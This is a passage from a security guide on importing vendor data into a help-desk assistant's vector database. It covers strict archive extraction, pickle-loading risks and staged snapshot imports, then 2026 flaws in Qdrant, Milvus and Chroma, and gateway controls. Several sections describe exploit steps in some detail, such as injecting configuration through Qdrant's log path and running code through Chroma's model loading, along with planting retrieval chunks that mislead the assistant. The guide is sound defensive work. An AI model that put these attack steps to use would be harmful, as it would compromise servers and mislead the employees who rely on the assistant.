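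If an extractor had refused links and worked in a private, empty directory, no archive could have exploited these flaws. Such an extractor should still open files through openat2 or os.Root, in case its checks are wrong.

### A strict extractor

The pseudocode below accepts only what a database restore normally needs. Suppose the software vendor's legitimate snapshots unpack to about 2 GB in 400 entries, at most five levels deep. Limits of 4 GB, 1,000 entries and eight levels would leave room for growth.

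```
function extract(archive, parent, limits):
    # Start with an empty directory that only this account can use.
    name = random_name()
    create directory name in parent, permissions 0700, fail if it exists
    root = open directory name in parent, without following links
    entries = 0
    bytes = 0

    try:
        for entry in archive:                  # one pass, in archive order
            entries = entries + 1              # directories count too
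            if entries > limits.entries: fail

            # Links, devices, pipes and unknown types all fail here.
            if entry.type is not FILE or DIRECTORY: fail

            # Split the name once and use only these parts from now on.
            parts = split(entry.name, "/")
            if entry.type is DIRECTORY and last part is "":
                remove last part               # allows "segments/"
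            if parts is empty or length(parts) > limits.depth: fail
            for part in parts:
                if part is "", "." or "..": fail
                if part is longer than 100 characters: fail
                if part has characters other than A-Z a-z 0-9 . _ -: fail

            # Go down one directory at a time from the root handle.
            dir = root
            for part in parts except the last:
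                create directory part in dir, permissions 0700, if missing
                dir = open directory part in dir, without following links

            if entry.type is DIRECTORY:
                create directory last part in dir, permissions 0700, if missing
                open it as a directory, without following links, then close it
                continue

            # Never replace anything, and ignore the archive's permissions.
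            out = create file last part in dir, permissions 0600,
                  without following links, fail if it exists
            for block in entry.data:           # small blocks, such as 64 KB
                bytes = bytes + length(block)
                if bytes > limits.bytes: fail  # check before writing
                write block to out
            close out

        return root

    on any error:
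        delete directory name from parent, without following links
        report the error and stop
```

An absolute name such as "/srv/app" fails because splitting it produces an empty first part. The extractor creates directories with permissions 0700 and files with 0600, so only the account that runs it can use them. Setting permissions at creation also makes a later chmod call unnecessary.

When a program opens one directory at a time, each path component is the last one in the path passed to that call. O_NOFOLLOW, which checks only the last component, is therefore enough on systems without openat2, and no component can end in a slash. Programs must also close handles they no longer need, a step the pseudocode omits for brevity.

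The tar format allows several versions of one file, with later versions replacing earlier ones. That was useful for updating tapes, but the extractor rejects duplicates because a fresh snapshot shouldn't contain any. Some legitimate archives start every name with "./". If the database's own snapshots do this, the extractor can remove the prefix before checking the rest of the name.

If an archive has at most 1,000 entries, each at most eight levels deep, the extractor can create no more than 8,000 files and directories, even when the archive leaves out entries for parent directories. The byte limit counts what the extractor writes, as the decompression limits for uploads do. The archive reader may still crash or use too much memory, so the extractor should run with the same kind of isolation as the document converter, and with the same kind of limits enforced from outside the process.

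### Test archives

A reviewer should run these tests on a spare machine, with a marker directory next to the restore directory. The marker directory should contain one file whose contents and permissions the reviewer has recorded. The account that runs the extractor must be able to write there. Otherwise, the operating system may block a write outside the restore directory and make a faulty extractor look safe.

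The harmless archives below each have one unusual property. Where an archive needs an outside target, it should be the marker directory. The expected results are for the strict extractor:

| Archive | Expected result |
|---|---|
| An ordinary snapshot from the database | Accepts it, and every file matches the original |
| A name that uses ".." to leave the directory | Refuses |
| A name that uses ".." but stays inside | Refuses |
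| An absolute name | Refuses |
| A symbolic link to a file inside the archive | Refuses |
| A symbolic link to the marker directory, then a file whose path goes through it | Refuses at the link |
| A symbolic link to the marker directory, then a directory entry with the same name | Refuses at the link, and the marker's permissions stay the same |
| A symbolic link with an empty name, or a name ending in a slash | Refuses |
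| A hard link to an ordinary file | Refuses |
| A hard link to a symbolic link in a deeper directory | Refuses at the first link |
| Nested directories with a total path longer than 4,096 bytes | Refuses at the depth or name limit |
| A pipe or device file | Refuses |
| Two files with the same name | Refuses at the second file |
| Two names that differ only in capital letters | Accepts both on a file system that distinguishes them, otherwise refuses the second |
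| A name containing a backslash or control character | Refuses |
| A file that anyone may write, owned by root | Accepts it with permissions 0600 and the extractor's own account as owner |
| Files that together exceed the byte limit by one byte | Refuses before writing the last block |
| 1,001 directories and no files | Refuses at the last directory |
| An archive that ends in the middle of a file | Refuses |

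After each refusal, the restore directory should be gone and the marker directory unchanged.

Other extractors may behave differently without being unsafe. For example, Python's data filter accepts a link to a file inside the archive and removes the leading slash from an absolute name. Any change to the marker directory is a failure in every product.

These archives can't test for interference by another process. To test for that, the reviewer can use the extractor's account to run a small program that repeatedly replaces a subdirectory with a link to the marker directory during extraction. The extraction may fail, but the marker should never change. The reviewer should repeat all the tests after updating the archive library or the language, because both June 2026 bypasses affected Python versions that already had the fixes from 2025.

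## Importing a snapshot through a disposable database

A strict extractor controls where a snapshot's files go, but the database still has to load them, and the loading code can have flaws too. The help desk avoids both risks if it adds the vendor's troubleshooting articles to its store without restoring the snapshot there.

### Rebuilding, importing records or restoring

If the vendor can supply the original articles, the company can rebuild the collection by sending them through the same checks, converter and embedding model as the contractor's guide. Qdrant notes that re-embedding requires the original data, though some collections keep it in their payloads.

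A vendor that has only the finished collection can export it as plain records, for example one JSON object per chunk with the text and the article's identifier. The ingestion service checks each record against its schema and computes a new embedding, and the database builds its own index. No program at the company has to read the vendor's index or settings.

| Route | What the company has to trust | Time | What it preserves |
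|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild from documents | Its own converter, in a sandbox | Longest, because it repeats every step | The wording of the articles |
| Record import | A parser for a simple text format | Embedding and indexing | Text, chunk boundaries and metadata |
| Native restore | The code that unpacks and loads snapshots, and everyone who could have changed the file | Shortest | Everything, including vectors, index, settings and any tampering with them |

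All three routes preserve false statements in the articles, so the text checks apply whichever one the company chooses.

For a vendor's collection, record import is usually the best choice. Embedding a million chunks costs about $5 at the price quoted earlier, so speed is seldom a good reason to restore an outsider's snapshot. Qdrant also offers a migration tool that imports vectors from other providers' databases. It saves work, but the company would still have to recompute the vectors to remove any planted ones.

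For its own backups, the company can instead use a native restore, which quickly recovers the collection after a disk failure with the same identifiers and vectors. The company can sign each backup when it creates it. The database must still be patched, because data that users add might influence the file names in a backup, as in Weaviate's flaw.

### Index files that run code when loaded

Some index files can run arbitrary code when loaded, usually because they use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Python's *pickle* page warns that the module "is not secure" and that malicious data can exploit it in this way.

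Snyk's *guide to python pickle* explains that an object can specify how Python should save it by naming a function and its arguments. When a program loads the file, Python calls that function with those arguments to recreate the object. In a harmless file, the function might build a date or a table, but an attacker can name a function that runs system commands.

A path check doesn't help here, because the malicious file can be a single regular file with an ordinary name in the right directory. Checking the loaded object doesn't help either, since Python has already called the function by then.

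LangChain, one of the RAG frameworks mentioned earlier, had this flaw in its support for Faiss, Meta's open-source vector search library. NVD's *CVE-2024-5998 Detail* (2024) describes how LangChain's FAISS.deserialize_from_bytes function loaded untrusted pickle data, which let an attacker run commands. Its description of the flaw as affecting "the latest version" is out of date, since GitLab's *CVE-2024-5998* (2024) lists version 0.2.4 of the langchain-community package as fixed. GitLab's score of 7.8 is for a local attack that requires user action, so it understates the risk to a service that loads indexes automatically.

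LangChain's loader for saved FAISS indexes now raises an error unless the developer sets `allow_dangerous_deserialization` to True. LangChain's *load_local* page documents the same parameter for Annoy, another vector search library. It defaults to False, and the page warns that an attacker can alter a pickle file to run code on the machine that loads it.

The parameter makes the developer accept the risk explicitly, but it doesn't make the file any safer. Many developers will set it to True without thinking about the risk, because LangChain's own example of saving and loading an index does. That is reasonable in the example, where the program loads an index it has just saved. But a developer who copies the line to load a downloaded index gives the index's author control of the process.

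The same mistake keeps turning up in other projects:

- INCIBE's *CVE-2024-14021* (2026) covers a LlamaIndex loader that read a pickle file from a directory the user supplied, in versions up to 0.11.6.
- Safety's *PyPI* (2026) entry for mem0, a library that gives AI assistants a memory, describes the flaw in its Faiss storage code.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15535* (2026) reports unsafe loading of an index metadata file in the research project self-rag. An exploit was already public, and the project had not responded to the report.

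A reviewer can search the company's code and its dependencies for pickle.load, pickle.loads and the LangChain parameter. Each matching call should load only files that the same service wrote, from a directory that only that service can write to.

An index file can be dangerous to load even if it contains no pickle data. Faiss has its own binary format, and NewReleases' *pypi faiss-cpu 1.14.2* lists about 40 code changes that make the loader stricter. Several stop a malformed file from making the loader reserve huge amounts of memory. Aikido describes further flaws, fixed in Faiss 1.14.3, that could let a malformed index crash the process or keep the processor busy during loading. None of these entries mentions code execution, but Faiss is written in C++, where memory errors can sometimes lead to it. The company should therefore treat an index from outside as it treats a PDF from outside.

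### The staged import

Sometimes the company can't avoid a restore. The vendor may refuse to supply anything but a snapshot, or a snapshot may be the only surviving copy of an old collection. The company can then restore it into a database that it will destroy afterwards, and take only records out:

1. Verify the snapshot's signature and checksum, using a key and a value obtained separately from the file.
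2. Choose a database version that can read the snapshot, with the latest fixes available for that version.
3. List the archive's entries in a sandbox. Refuse it if it contains links, unsafe names or far more data than expected.
4. Restore it into a new instance with no network, no secrets and no access to a production disk.
5. Compare the instance's files before and after the restore, and stop if anything changed outside its data directory.
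6. Check the restored collection.
7. Export the text and permitted metadata as plain records.
8. Send the records through the ingestion service into a new production collection.
9. Destroy the instance and its disk.

This is a lot of work for one set of articles, so the company has another reason to press the vendor for records. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a comparable approach for moving data between systems with different levels of trust. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the centre describes such a transfer as a pipeline of functions. The guidance is for organisations that expect a targeted attack and would suffer significantly from one.

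#### Signature and checksum

A checksum is only a hash of the file, so if the vendor publishes it beside the download, someone who breaks into the website can replace both. A signature is harder to forge because it requires the vendor's private key. The company should get the matching public key from a person it knows when it signs the contract, and never from the download page.

An old signature stays valid, so an attacker could offer last year's genuine snapshot, including an article the vendor has since withdrawn as unsafe. To prevent this, the vendor signs a short manifest containing the snapshot's hash, the date, the collection's name, the database version, the embedding model, the number of records and a list of the articles, and the company refuses any manifest older than the last one it accepted. The manifest also supplies the expected values for the later checks.

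The file could still change between verification and restore. Qdrant's *snapshots api* code includes an optional checksum for restoring an uploaded snapshot. If the administrator passes in the verified checksum, the database can check its copy before loading it.

As with signed vectors, a valid signature doesn't make the contents safe, so the rest of the procedure has to treat the snapshot as malicious.

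#### Matching the version

Besides the limit on minor versions described earlier, Qdrant can't restore a snapshot to a release older than the one that made it, so a snapshot from 1.18.1 won't restore to 1.18.0. Other products have limits that are harder to predict. In *Snapshot Backward Compatibility for Minor Version Upgrades*, a user of OpenSearch, a search engine, reports that a snapshot made with version 1.3.15 failed to restore to 1.3.11, but that one made before the upgrade restored normally.

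The disposable instance can run a different database version from production, because plain records don't depend on the database's storage format. The company can use an old version to read an old snapshot, then load the records into its current one.

#### Restoring without a network

An instance with no network access can't fetch a snapshot from a URL, so the operator attaches the file as a read-only disk. Qdrant says its hosted service doesn't support restores from a URL either, because it blocks all outgoing traffic for security.

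An administrator can then upload the file from inside the same isolated machine. With Qdrant, the upload must set the restore priority to "snapshot". The default gives priority to data already in the cluster, so a new collection would stay empty. A single-node instance can also restore a snapshot at startup, but Qdrant exits with an error if the target collection already exists and the administrator hasn't forced an overwrite.

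The instance needs limits on memory, disk and time, as the document converter does. A small export program runs beside it, queries it over the machine's internal address and writes the records to an output stream. A process outside the sandbox reads that stream and stops reading after a fixed number of bytes.

#### Watching for stray writes

A read-only file system would block most writes outside the data directory, but a blocked write may leave no trace except a line in a log. On a disposable machine that holds nothing valuable, the operator can let the write succeed. The operator hashes every file before the restore, stops the instance afterwards, and uses another machine to check its disk against those hashes. If the check ran inside the instance, code from the snapshot could alter the result.

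Some changes are normal, such as new log entries and temporary files. The operator can list these in advance by restoring one of the company's own harmless snapshots. Any other change, such as a new start-up script, is a reason to reject the vendor's snapshot and contact them.

Finding no stray writes doesn't prove that the snapshot is safe. Malicious code could have run only in memory, or done nothing because it found no network. So everything that leaves the instance is still untrusted, including the results of any check that relied on the restored database to report its own contents.

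#### Why the company shouldn't copy the files

Copying the restored data directory to production, or making a new snapshot of the clean-looking instance, would save hours of embedding and indexing but bring back most of the original risk. The production database would still load an index that came from outside, and a malformed index that did nothing visible in the disposable instance might crash the production one or exploit a flaw in it. Links could also survive in the copied directory. In Qdrant's CVE-2024-3829, a link in a restored collection caused harm only later, when someone made a new snapshot.

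An attacker can do much less with records than with a snapshot, because each record has only an identifier, some text and a few fields of known types, and the ingestion service rejects everything else. The exporter should omit the vendor's vectors, since the service will compute new ones. The exporter must write JSON or a similar plain format, never pickle.

### Checking the restored collection

A restore can also go wrong without an attacker. In *Toward Understanding Bugs in Vector Database Management Systems*, Xie, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,671 apparent bug fixes in 15 open-source vector databases and confirmed 1,463 bugs, 182 of them in storage. About 75 of the storage bugs affected how databases saved, validated, recovered or otherwise processed stored data. Some made databases reject valid data or crash while reading it back.

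One bug in Milvus stopped the database from restoring its data after a crash. In pgvecto.rs, a power loss could leave the database unrecoverable. Neither case involved a snapshot, but restoring one also requires rebuilding a working database from saved files. Of the 27 bugs in Qdrant, 11 were in storage, which Xie and colleagues attribute to its custom storage system, including its snapshot code. These figures count bugs that developers fixed, so they don't measure how often restores fail. Because such bugs exist, missing records are weak evidence of an attack. The company should stop the import whether the cause is a bug or an attack.

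The checks below apply to the vendor's snapshot. The expected values come from the signed manifest or the company's own rules:

| Check | Passes if | A failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records | It equals the manifest's number | Partial restore, wrong priority setting or planted records |
| Vector dimensions | They match the embedding model | Wrong model or damaged data |
| Sources | Every record names an article in the manifest, and every article has records | Planted or missing articles |
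| Metadata | It has only known fields, with the expected types | Conversion error or an attempt to set a trusted field |
| Stored settings | The distance measure and index settings match the manifest | Wrong configuration or tampering |
| Test queries | Staff can explain every unexpected result | Faulty index, altered vectors or planted text |

Matching counts prove little on their own. According to Qdrant's *Data Integrity Verification* page, the total can be right while the data is wrong if different vectors were given the same identifier. An attacker who replaces an article's text also leaves the count unchanged. A hash of each article's text in the manifest would expose that change, unless the attacker could sign a new manifest.

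A wrong distance measure is easy to miss because searches still return results. For example, a change from cosine similarity to dot product would favour long vectors. The production collection should take its settings from the company's configuration, never from the snapshot. The comparison only helps explain odd results.

A change of type can affect security. Qdrant gives the example of a true/false value that arrives as the text "true", so a filter for the value true finds nothing. Suppose the help desk excludes chunks whose "draft" field is true. After such a conversion, the filter would exclude nothing, and the assistant would start quoting drafts.

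The company should check every record's source and fields. Sampling works for faults that affect many records, but it is a poor way to find a few planted ones. If five of 100,000 records are malicious, a random sample of 1,000 includes at least one with this probability:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Qdrant's sample code is even weaker against an attacker because it reads only the first 1,000 records the database returns. An attacker who can choose the records' identifiers could probably keep planted records out of that group.

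### Test queries

The company can use a fixed set of questions to test what employees will receive. Qdrant's *Pre-Migration Baseline* page recommends saving each question's vector, filters and original results before a move. The company can do this when it replaces an earlier version of the vendor's collection. For a first import, it can recompute the embeddings from the exported text and compare each question with all of them, without using an index. With 200 questions and 100,000 chunks, that is only 20 million comparisons.

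Comparing the snapshot's search results with exact results from recomputed embeddings reveals vectors that don't match their text, but it misses a chunk with false text because that chunk appears in both sets of results. Comparing them with results from last month's collection reveals any new chunk that now ranks highly, so a reviewer can read it.

Testing has to wait until the database has finished building its index. Qdrant's *Diagnosing Discrepancies* page explains that until then, the database compares the query with every vector it hasn't indexed, so the results look better than they will once indexing is done.

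Even a correct import won't reproduce the earlier results exactly. The usual measure is recall@10, the share of the original top ten that also appears in the new top ten. According to Qdrant's *Search Quality Verification* page, a correct migration often scores between 0.85 and 0.95, partly because the index is approximate and depends on the order in which records arrive. The page sets these thresholds for a pass:

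| Recall@10 over all test queries | Pass |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.85 or more |
| Median | 0.90 or more |
| Lowest 5% of queries | 0.60 or more |
| Lowest single query | 0.50 or more |

Qdrant wrote these thresholds to catch migration errors, and they can miss extensive tampering. Suppose one planted chunk ranks second for every query and the results otherwise keep their order. Nine of the original ten results remain, so recall is 0.90 for every query and the collection passes on all four measures. It also passes the page's quicker test, which requires the first result to match for at least 80% of queries.

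The help desk should therefore use the averages to find faults and have someone look at each chunk new to the top five, since those are the ones the assistant reads.

The number of questions limits what even a careful reviewer can find. Suppose tampering affects 2% of employees' questions, the company draws 200 test questions independently from the same population, and the reviewer recognises every affected result. The chance that the test contains no affected question at all is:

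0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018, or 1.8%

The chance rises quickly when the tampering is narrower or the test is smaller:

| Questions affected | 50 test questions all miss it | 200 test questions all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 1.8% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% |

Qdrant suggests at least 50 queries for its statistical test, but 50 would miss the 2% case more than a third of the time. The queries also have to be independent. Two hundred rewordings of ten queries are closer to ten independent queries than to 200, and ten would miss the same tampering 82% of the time.

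An attacker who targets one subject can escape the test. If a planted chunk appears only for questions about resetting a VPN password, and the test set has none, the test will miss it however many other questions the company asks. Anyone who knows the fixed set, including a vendor that helped write it, could make sure of this by avoiding its subjects.

The company should keep its questions private, add a fresh random sample from the assistant's logs for each import, and write questions by hand on high-risk subjects such as passwords and payments. These additions make narrow tampering harder, but the attacker can always pick a subject that no one thought to test. So the company still needs to review unfamiliar addresses in the exported records and run the other text checks, both of which cover every chunk.

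After the production database has built its own index from the records, the administrator can run the same questions again. If the results are acceptable, the administrator switches the assistant to the new collection. Qdrant lets a collection have an alias, a second name that applications can use, so the administrator only has to change which collection the alias points to. Collection snapshots don't include aliases, which suits this procedure because an outside file shouldn't determine which collection the assistant searches.

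## Closing other routes to file writes and code execution in vector databases

The staged import keeps the vendor's files away from the production database, but that database still answers network requests, some of which can make a database write files or load code without using a snapshot. In the first half of 2026, researchers disclosed such flaws in three open-source vector databases. Qdrant let a client choose where the server wrote its log, Milvus left management functions open to anyone who could reach them, and Chroma ran code that came with an embedding model.

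### A read-only key that could write files

Qdrant lets a client change a running server's log settings, including the log file's path, by sending a request to /logger. From version 1.9.3, the server accepted any path, and it checked that the caller had a valid key but not that the key allowed changes to settings. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25628 Detail* (2026), a caller with read-only access could therefore append text to files of their choice.

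The help desk's assistant has a key like this. An attacker who broke into the assistant and copied its key could change files on the database server, even though they could not change any chunks through normal requests.

The attacker can influence the appended text because a log repeats parts of the requests it records. OSV's *GHSA-f632-vm87-2m2f* (2026) describes how this could change Qdrant's configuration:

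1. The attacker sets the log path to an optional configuration file that doesn't exist yet.
2. They send a request with a collection name that contains line breaks and a configuration setting. Qdrant finds no such collection and returns an error, but it writes the name to the log with the line breaks intact.
3. When Qdrant next restarts, it reads the log as a configuration file, which takes priority over the main one.

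The attack works even with ordinary log lines in the file, because the result is still valid YAML, the text format Qdrant uses for settings. In the demonstration, the new setting let the attacker read every file in the container through Qdrant's web interface. An attacker could also set their own master key. The advisory also demonstrates code execution by appending to a system file, normally writable only by root, that controls what Linux loads into new programs.

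The advisory recommends either limiting the request to administrators or removing it, and keeping log files in a dedicated directory. Qdrant's hosted service was not affected because its configuration directory is not writable.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25628* (2026) and OSV list 1.15.6 as the fixed version, while NVD lists 1.16.0. Operators can install 1.16.0 or later to satisfy both. The severity score of 8.5 assumes that the attack is difficult to carry out. The attack is easier on a server that has a writable configuration directory and restarts automatically after a crash, and the same formula gives 9.9 without that assumption.

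### Milvus's open management port

Milvus uses port 9091 for monitoring and management, and exposes it by default. OSV's *GHSA-7ppg-37fh-vcr6* (2026) describes two flaws on that port. Averlon's *CVE-2026-26190* lists both under a single CVE number with a score of 9.8.

Milvus exposed its API on port 9091 as well as on its main ports, but port 9091 required no login, even when the operator had switched on authentication for the main ports. Anyone who could reach port 9091 could add records, delete collections, create users and change passwords. The login on the main port worked correctly, so testing it would not have revealed the problem.

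The same port had a debugging function that ran expressions inside the Milvus program. It required a token, but the token defaulted to the value of an unrelated setting that is the same in every standard installation. With this token, an attacker could read the keys to Milvus's file storage, copy password hashes or stop the service.

An attacker could also use the debugging function to write files by changing the access log's directory, file name and line format. Setting the format gives the attacker more control over the file's contents than in Qdrant's case, where log lines surrounded the attacker's text. The advisory lists code execution as a potential result.

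Operators who can't upgrade should block outside access to port 9091. Changing the default token protects only the debugging function and leaves the API open. Blocking the port is still worthwhile after the upgrade, because only the company's monitoring system needs to connect to it.

CVE-2025-64513 is an earlier Milvus flaw in the proxy, the component that receives requests from applications. Blocking port 9091 would not have protected against it. Wiz's *CVE-2025-64513* traces the flaw to the proxy wrongly trusting a request header called sourceID as a sign that the sender was authorised. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64513* (2025) describes the flaw as giving attackers full administrative access without a login. GCVE suggests removing the header from incoming requests at a gateway or load balancer as a temporary measure. This works only if every request to Milvus passes through that gateway or load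 balancer.

A Milvus server can have the fix for one of these problems and not the other:

| Milvus series | CVE-2025-64513 fixed in | CVE-2026-26190 fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.4.24 | No release listed |
| 2.5 | 2.5.21 | 2.5.27 |
| 2.6 | 2.6.5 | 2.6.10 |

Other programs in a retrieval system can have the same weakness. In October, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that the multiprocess server in LMCache, a cache for language models, let anyone run code without logging in if the operator had made the server reachable from other machines. No fix existed at the time. A port review should therefore cover every service on the database's network.

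### Chroma loaded the model before checking the caller

Chroma can compute embeddings itself, so a request to create a collection may name the embedding model to use. Tonglet (2026), in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, describes how the Python version of Chroma's server handled such a request. Tonglet works for the security company HiddenLayer, which found the flaw, CVE-2026-45829. The server did the following:

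1. It read the model's name and settings from the request.
2. It downloaded the model from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish one.
3. It loaded the model, and ran any Python code supplied with it if the request had set an option called trust_remote_code to true.
4. It checked the caller's credentials, found none and returned an error.

By the fourth step, the attacker's code had already run with the server's permissions, even though the response indicated that the request had failed. The code could read the stored data and any keys in the server's files or environment variables.

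The option has a legitimate use, because some models need their own code to work. Chroma checked only that each extra setting was a simple value, such as a number, text, or true/false, so setting the option to "true" passed the check. As with pickle files, loading the data then ran code its author had chosen.

Chroma also has a server written in Rust, which starts with `chroma run` and has been in the official Docker images since version 1.0.0. The security company Hadrian explains that requests to this server never reach the vulnerable code. A Rust server would still have the same flaw if it loaded a client's model before checking credentials.

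#### How many servers were vulnerable

Tonglet used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find exposed Chroma servers. Of these, 73% ran version 1.0.0 or later. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* reported this as the share of servers affected. But that version range also includes servers that run the Rust program, which Tonglet did not count separately.

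The difference could be large. Suppose there are 1,000 exposed servers, and 80% of those in the version range run the Rust program, a figure invented for illustration:

1,000 × 0.73 = 730 servers in the version range

730 × 0.20 = 146 servers running the vulnerable Python program

In that case, fewer than 15% of exposed servers would be vulnerable. The search also missed servers inside company networks, which an intruder or a dishonest employee may be able to reach.

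A package version can be misleading in other settings too. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832*, on a related flaw, notes that some of the company's AI products contain a vulnerable copy of Chroma but don't run its Python server by default. A reviewer should record both the installed version and the server program that is running.

#### No fixed version on record

HiddenLayer reported the flaw to Chroma on 17 February 2026, then tried several other channels. It had received no reply when it published its findings on 18 May. According to SecurityWeek, an independent researcher said they had reported the flaw in November 2025 and also received no reply.

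Version 1.5.9, released on 5 May according to pepy.tech's *chromadb* download statistics page, did not contain a fix. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) still listed no solution in mid-June. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-311* (2026), from the end of June, gives 1.5.9 as the last affected version, which could lead a scanner to treat any later release as safe. But the entry does not name a fixed version, and 1.5.9 may just have been the newest release when the entry was written.

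Later records for related Chroma flaws don't establish whether the problem has been fixed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026), from September, also lists affected versions only up to 1.5.9 and names no fix, while OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), updated on 28 October, describes version 0.4.17 "or later" as vulnerable. Operators should treat any Python Chroma server as vulnerable until Chroma names a fixed release or their own tests show that the server no longer loads models for unauthenticated users.

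#### The June advisories

Moving the credential check to the start would stop only attackers without accounts from using this flaw. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes CVE-2026-45833, in which the Python server checks the caller's credentials first and then loads whatever model the caller names. Anyone with permission to update a collection can therefore run code on the server. A complete fix also has to stop clients from passing such options to the model loader.

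HiddenLayer gives this flaw a score of 9.4. MITRE's *CVE-2026-45833* (2026) also includes a score of 7.5 from Red Hat, which considers the attack harder to carry out. Red Hat advises operators to make sure Chroma's trust_remote_code setting is off. In HiddenLayer's account, however, the client sends that option with the request, so operators may not find a setting on the server, and switching off a local default may not help.

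HiddenLayer published four more Chroma advisories on the same day. These flaws don't run code, but they let an account reach collections that belong to another tenant, meaning a separate customer or department on the same server:

- HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) reports that the Python server finds a collection by its identifier without checking who owns it. A comment in the code shows that the developers left the check out deliberately, because an identifier is enough to find the right collection.
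- HiddenLayer's advisory of the same title for the Rust server (2026) describes the same mistake there, as CVE-2026-8828.
- HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) concerns the permission system built into Chroma. It checks whether a user may write, for example, but not where, so permission to write to one collection applies to all of them.
- HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) covers an older version of the API, which never tells the permission system which tenant a request concerns. Operators can't switch this older version off.

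If the help desk used Chroma, an account meant to write only to the vendor guides could therefore change the company's policies. The Rust server would protect the host from the model-loading flaw but would not stop an account for one collection from writing to the other. The company would need a separate Chroma server for its policies, with credentials that no vendor-facing program has.

Chroma's permission system also has no effect until someone switches it on. The Chroma Cookbook notes that the database requires no authentication by default, so on many servers anyone may be able to exploit a flaw that would otherwise require an account. Moving to the Rust server can change other settings too, because Chroma's migration notes say that settings operators used to supply as environment variables now belong in a configuration file. After the move, the company should confirm that the new server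 still refuses requests without credentials.

### A gateway in front of the database

A company can't easily correct the order of checks inside someone else's database, but it can put a gateway in front of it. A gateway is a program that receives every request, verifies the sender and forwards only the requests that the sender is allowed to make. It can check the credentials in a request's headers before forwarding anything, which would have kept a stranger's request from reaching the code in Chroma that loads models.

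The gateway should hold a list of permitted requests for each account and refuse everything else. For the help desk, the list could look like this:

| Account | Permitted requests | Permitted source |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Searches in two named collections | The assistant's server |
| Ingestion service | Adding, replacing and deleting records, with vectors already computed | The ingestion server |
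| Restore administrator | Making and restoring snapshots | One administration machine |
| Configuration administrator | None, because this person edits the configuration file and restarts the database | The same administration machine |

As with file types, a list of forbidden requests would leave gaps. Chroma's older API runs its checks in the same faulty order, so a rule that blocked only the newer address for creating collections would leave the server open. A list of permitted requests would have prevented anyone from using the assistant's key to call Qdrant's /logger, even if nobody at the company knew that function existed.

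The gateway and the database must decode addresses the same way, or an attacker could use an encoded slash to disguise a forbidden request as a permitted one. The simplest rule is to refuse any address containing an encoded slash or line break. This rule would also have blocked the collection name in the attack on Qdrant's configuration.

For Chroma, the gateway also has to inspect request bodies, because a permitted update can carry a new model configuration. The help desk can avoid this inspection by denying every program the right to create collections or change their settings. An administrator makes these rare changes by hand. The ingestion service supplies finished vectors, so the database never needs an embedding model.

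A gateway is another program to maintain, and it can have flaws. It also does not protect against flaws in how the database handles requests the gateway must allow, such as ordinary searches. The remaining controls limit what an attacker can do after getting past the gateway.

### The deployment checklist

The table compares seven controls against the flaws above. "Chroma, no account" is CVE-2026-45829 and "Chroma, with account" is CVE-2026-45833. For the rows on accounts and rights, we assume that the gateway enforces both, because each of these databases had a flaw in its own checks.

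| Control | Would have stopped | Would have limited |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ports: only the gateway can reach the database, and only the monitoring server can reach its management port | Milvus port 9091, from any other machine | All the others, to attackers who can reach the gateway |
| Authentication before any processing | Chroma, no account | Milvus header flaw, to holders of a valid account |
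| Separate rights for reading, writing, restoring and configuring | Qdrant logging, with the assistant's key | Chroma, with account, to the few people who may change a collection's settings |
| No outbound network | Both Chroma flaws as published, because the server could not download the model | Theft of data after any other attack |
| Unprivileged user | Qdrant's route to code execution through a system file | File writes in Qdrant and Milvus, and the reach of code in Chroma |
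| Read-only system disk, including the configuration | Both Qdrant demonstrations | Milvus file writes, to the data directory |
| Prompt updates | Qdrant logging and both Milvus CVEs, once fixes existed | Nothing in Chroma while no fixed version exists |

Blocking outbound connections deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it would have stopped the Chroma attacks even if no one at the company had known about the flaw. It takes some planning because databases such as Milvus keep their data in separate storage services, so the firewall has to allow connections to those addresses and no others. Restores from a web address will stop working, but the staged import doesn't use them. Blocking is weaker against theft than against downloads, because an attacker who can send requests to the database may still read stolen data in its replies.

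With a read-only disk, the operator must decide in advance where the database may write. The help desk could give the database one volume for data and another for logs, with a size limit on the log volume so that a flood of requests can't fill the data disk. Neither volume should contain programs or configuration files.

None of these restrictions protects stored records from code running inside the database process, so the company should be able to rebuild its collections from the original documents. The database should also have no keys to other systems except those it needs for storage.

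Scanners rely on public records that can be wrong, so the company should also follow each database's release notes. It should also decide in advance how to respond to a serious flaw that has no fix. For Chroma's Python server, the reasonable response is to move to the Rust server and keep it reachable only from the gateway.

### Testing the deployment

A reviewer can check most of this on a spare copy of the system without using an exploit:

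- Scan the database server from an ordinary office computer. No port should answer. From the assistant's server, only the gateway should be reachable.
- Connect directly to the spare database and send a request without credentials to each address in the API, including older versions and the management port. Each one should fail.
- For Chroma, send a request without credentials to create a collection with a well-known model that contains no custom code, and record the server's network traffic. The server should refuse the request without trying to download anything.
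- Use the assistant's key to request a change of log file to a new, harmless name in a temporary directory. The gateway should refuse it, and the file should not appear.
- From inside the database's container, try to create a file in the configuration directory and to open a connection to an outside address. Both should fail.

The Chroma test has to bypass the gateway and temporarily allow outbound connections, or those controls would hide the flaw. The network record determines the result, because the vulnerable server also returned an error. The reviewer should delete any downloaded model before repeating the test, since a server may reuse a saved copy without contacting Hugging Face again.

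## Tracing and removing content after a bad import

If an employee reports that the assistant sent her to a password portal that doesn't belong to the company, the help desk has to find the chunk behind that answer, everything else from the same sender, and every copy of this material. How quickly it can do this depends on what the ingestion service recorded when the documents arrived.

### The ingestion record

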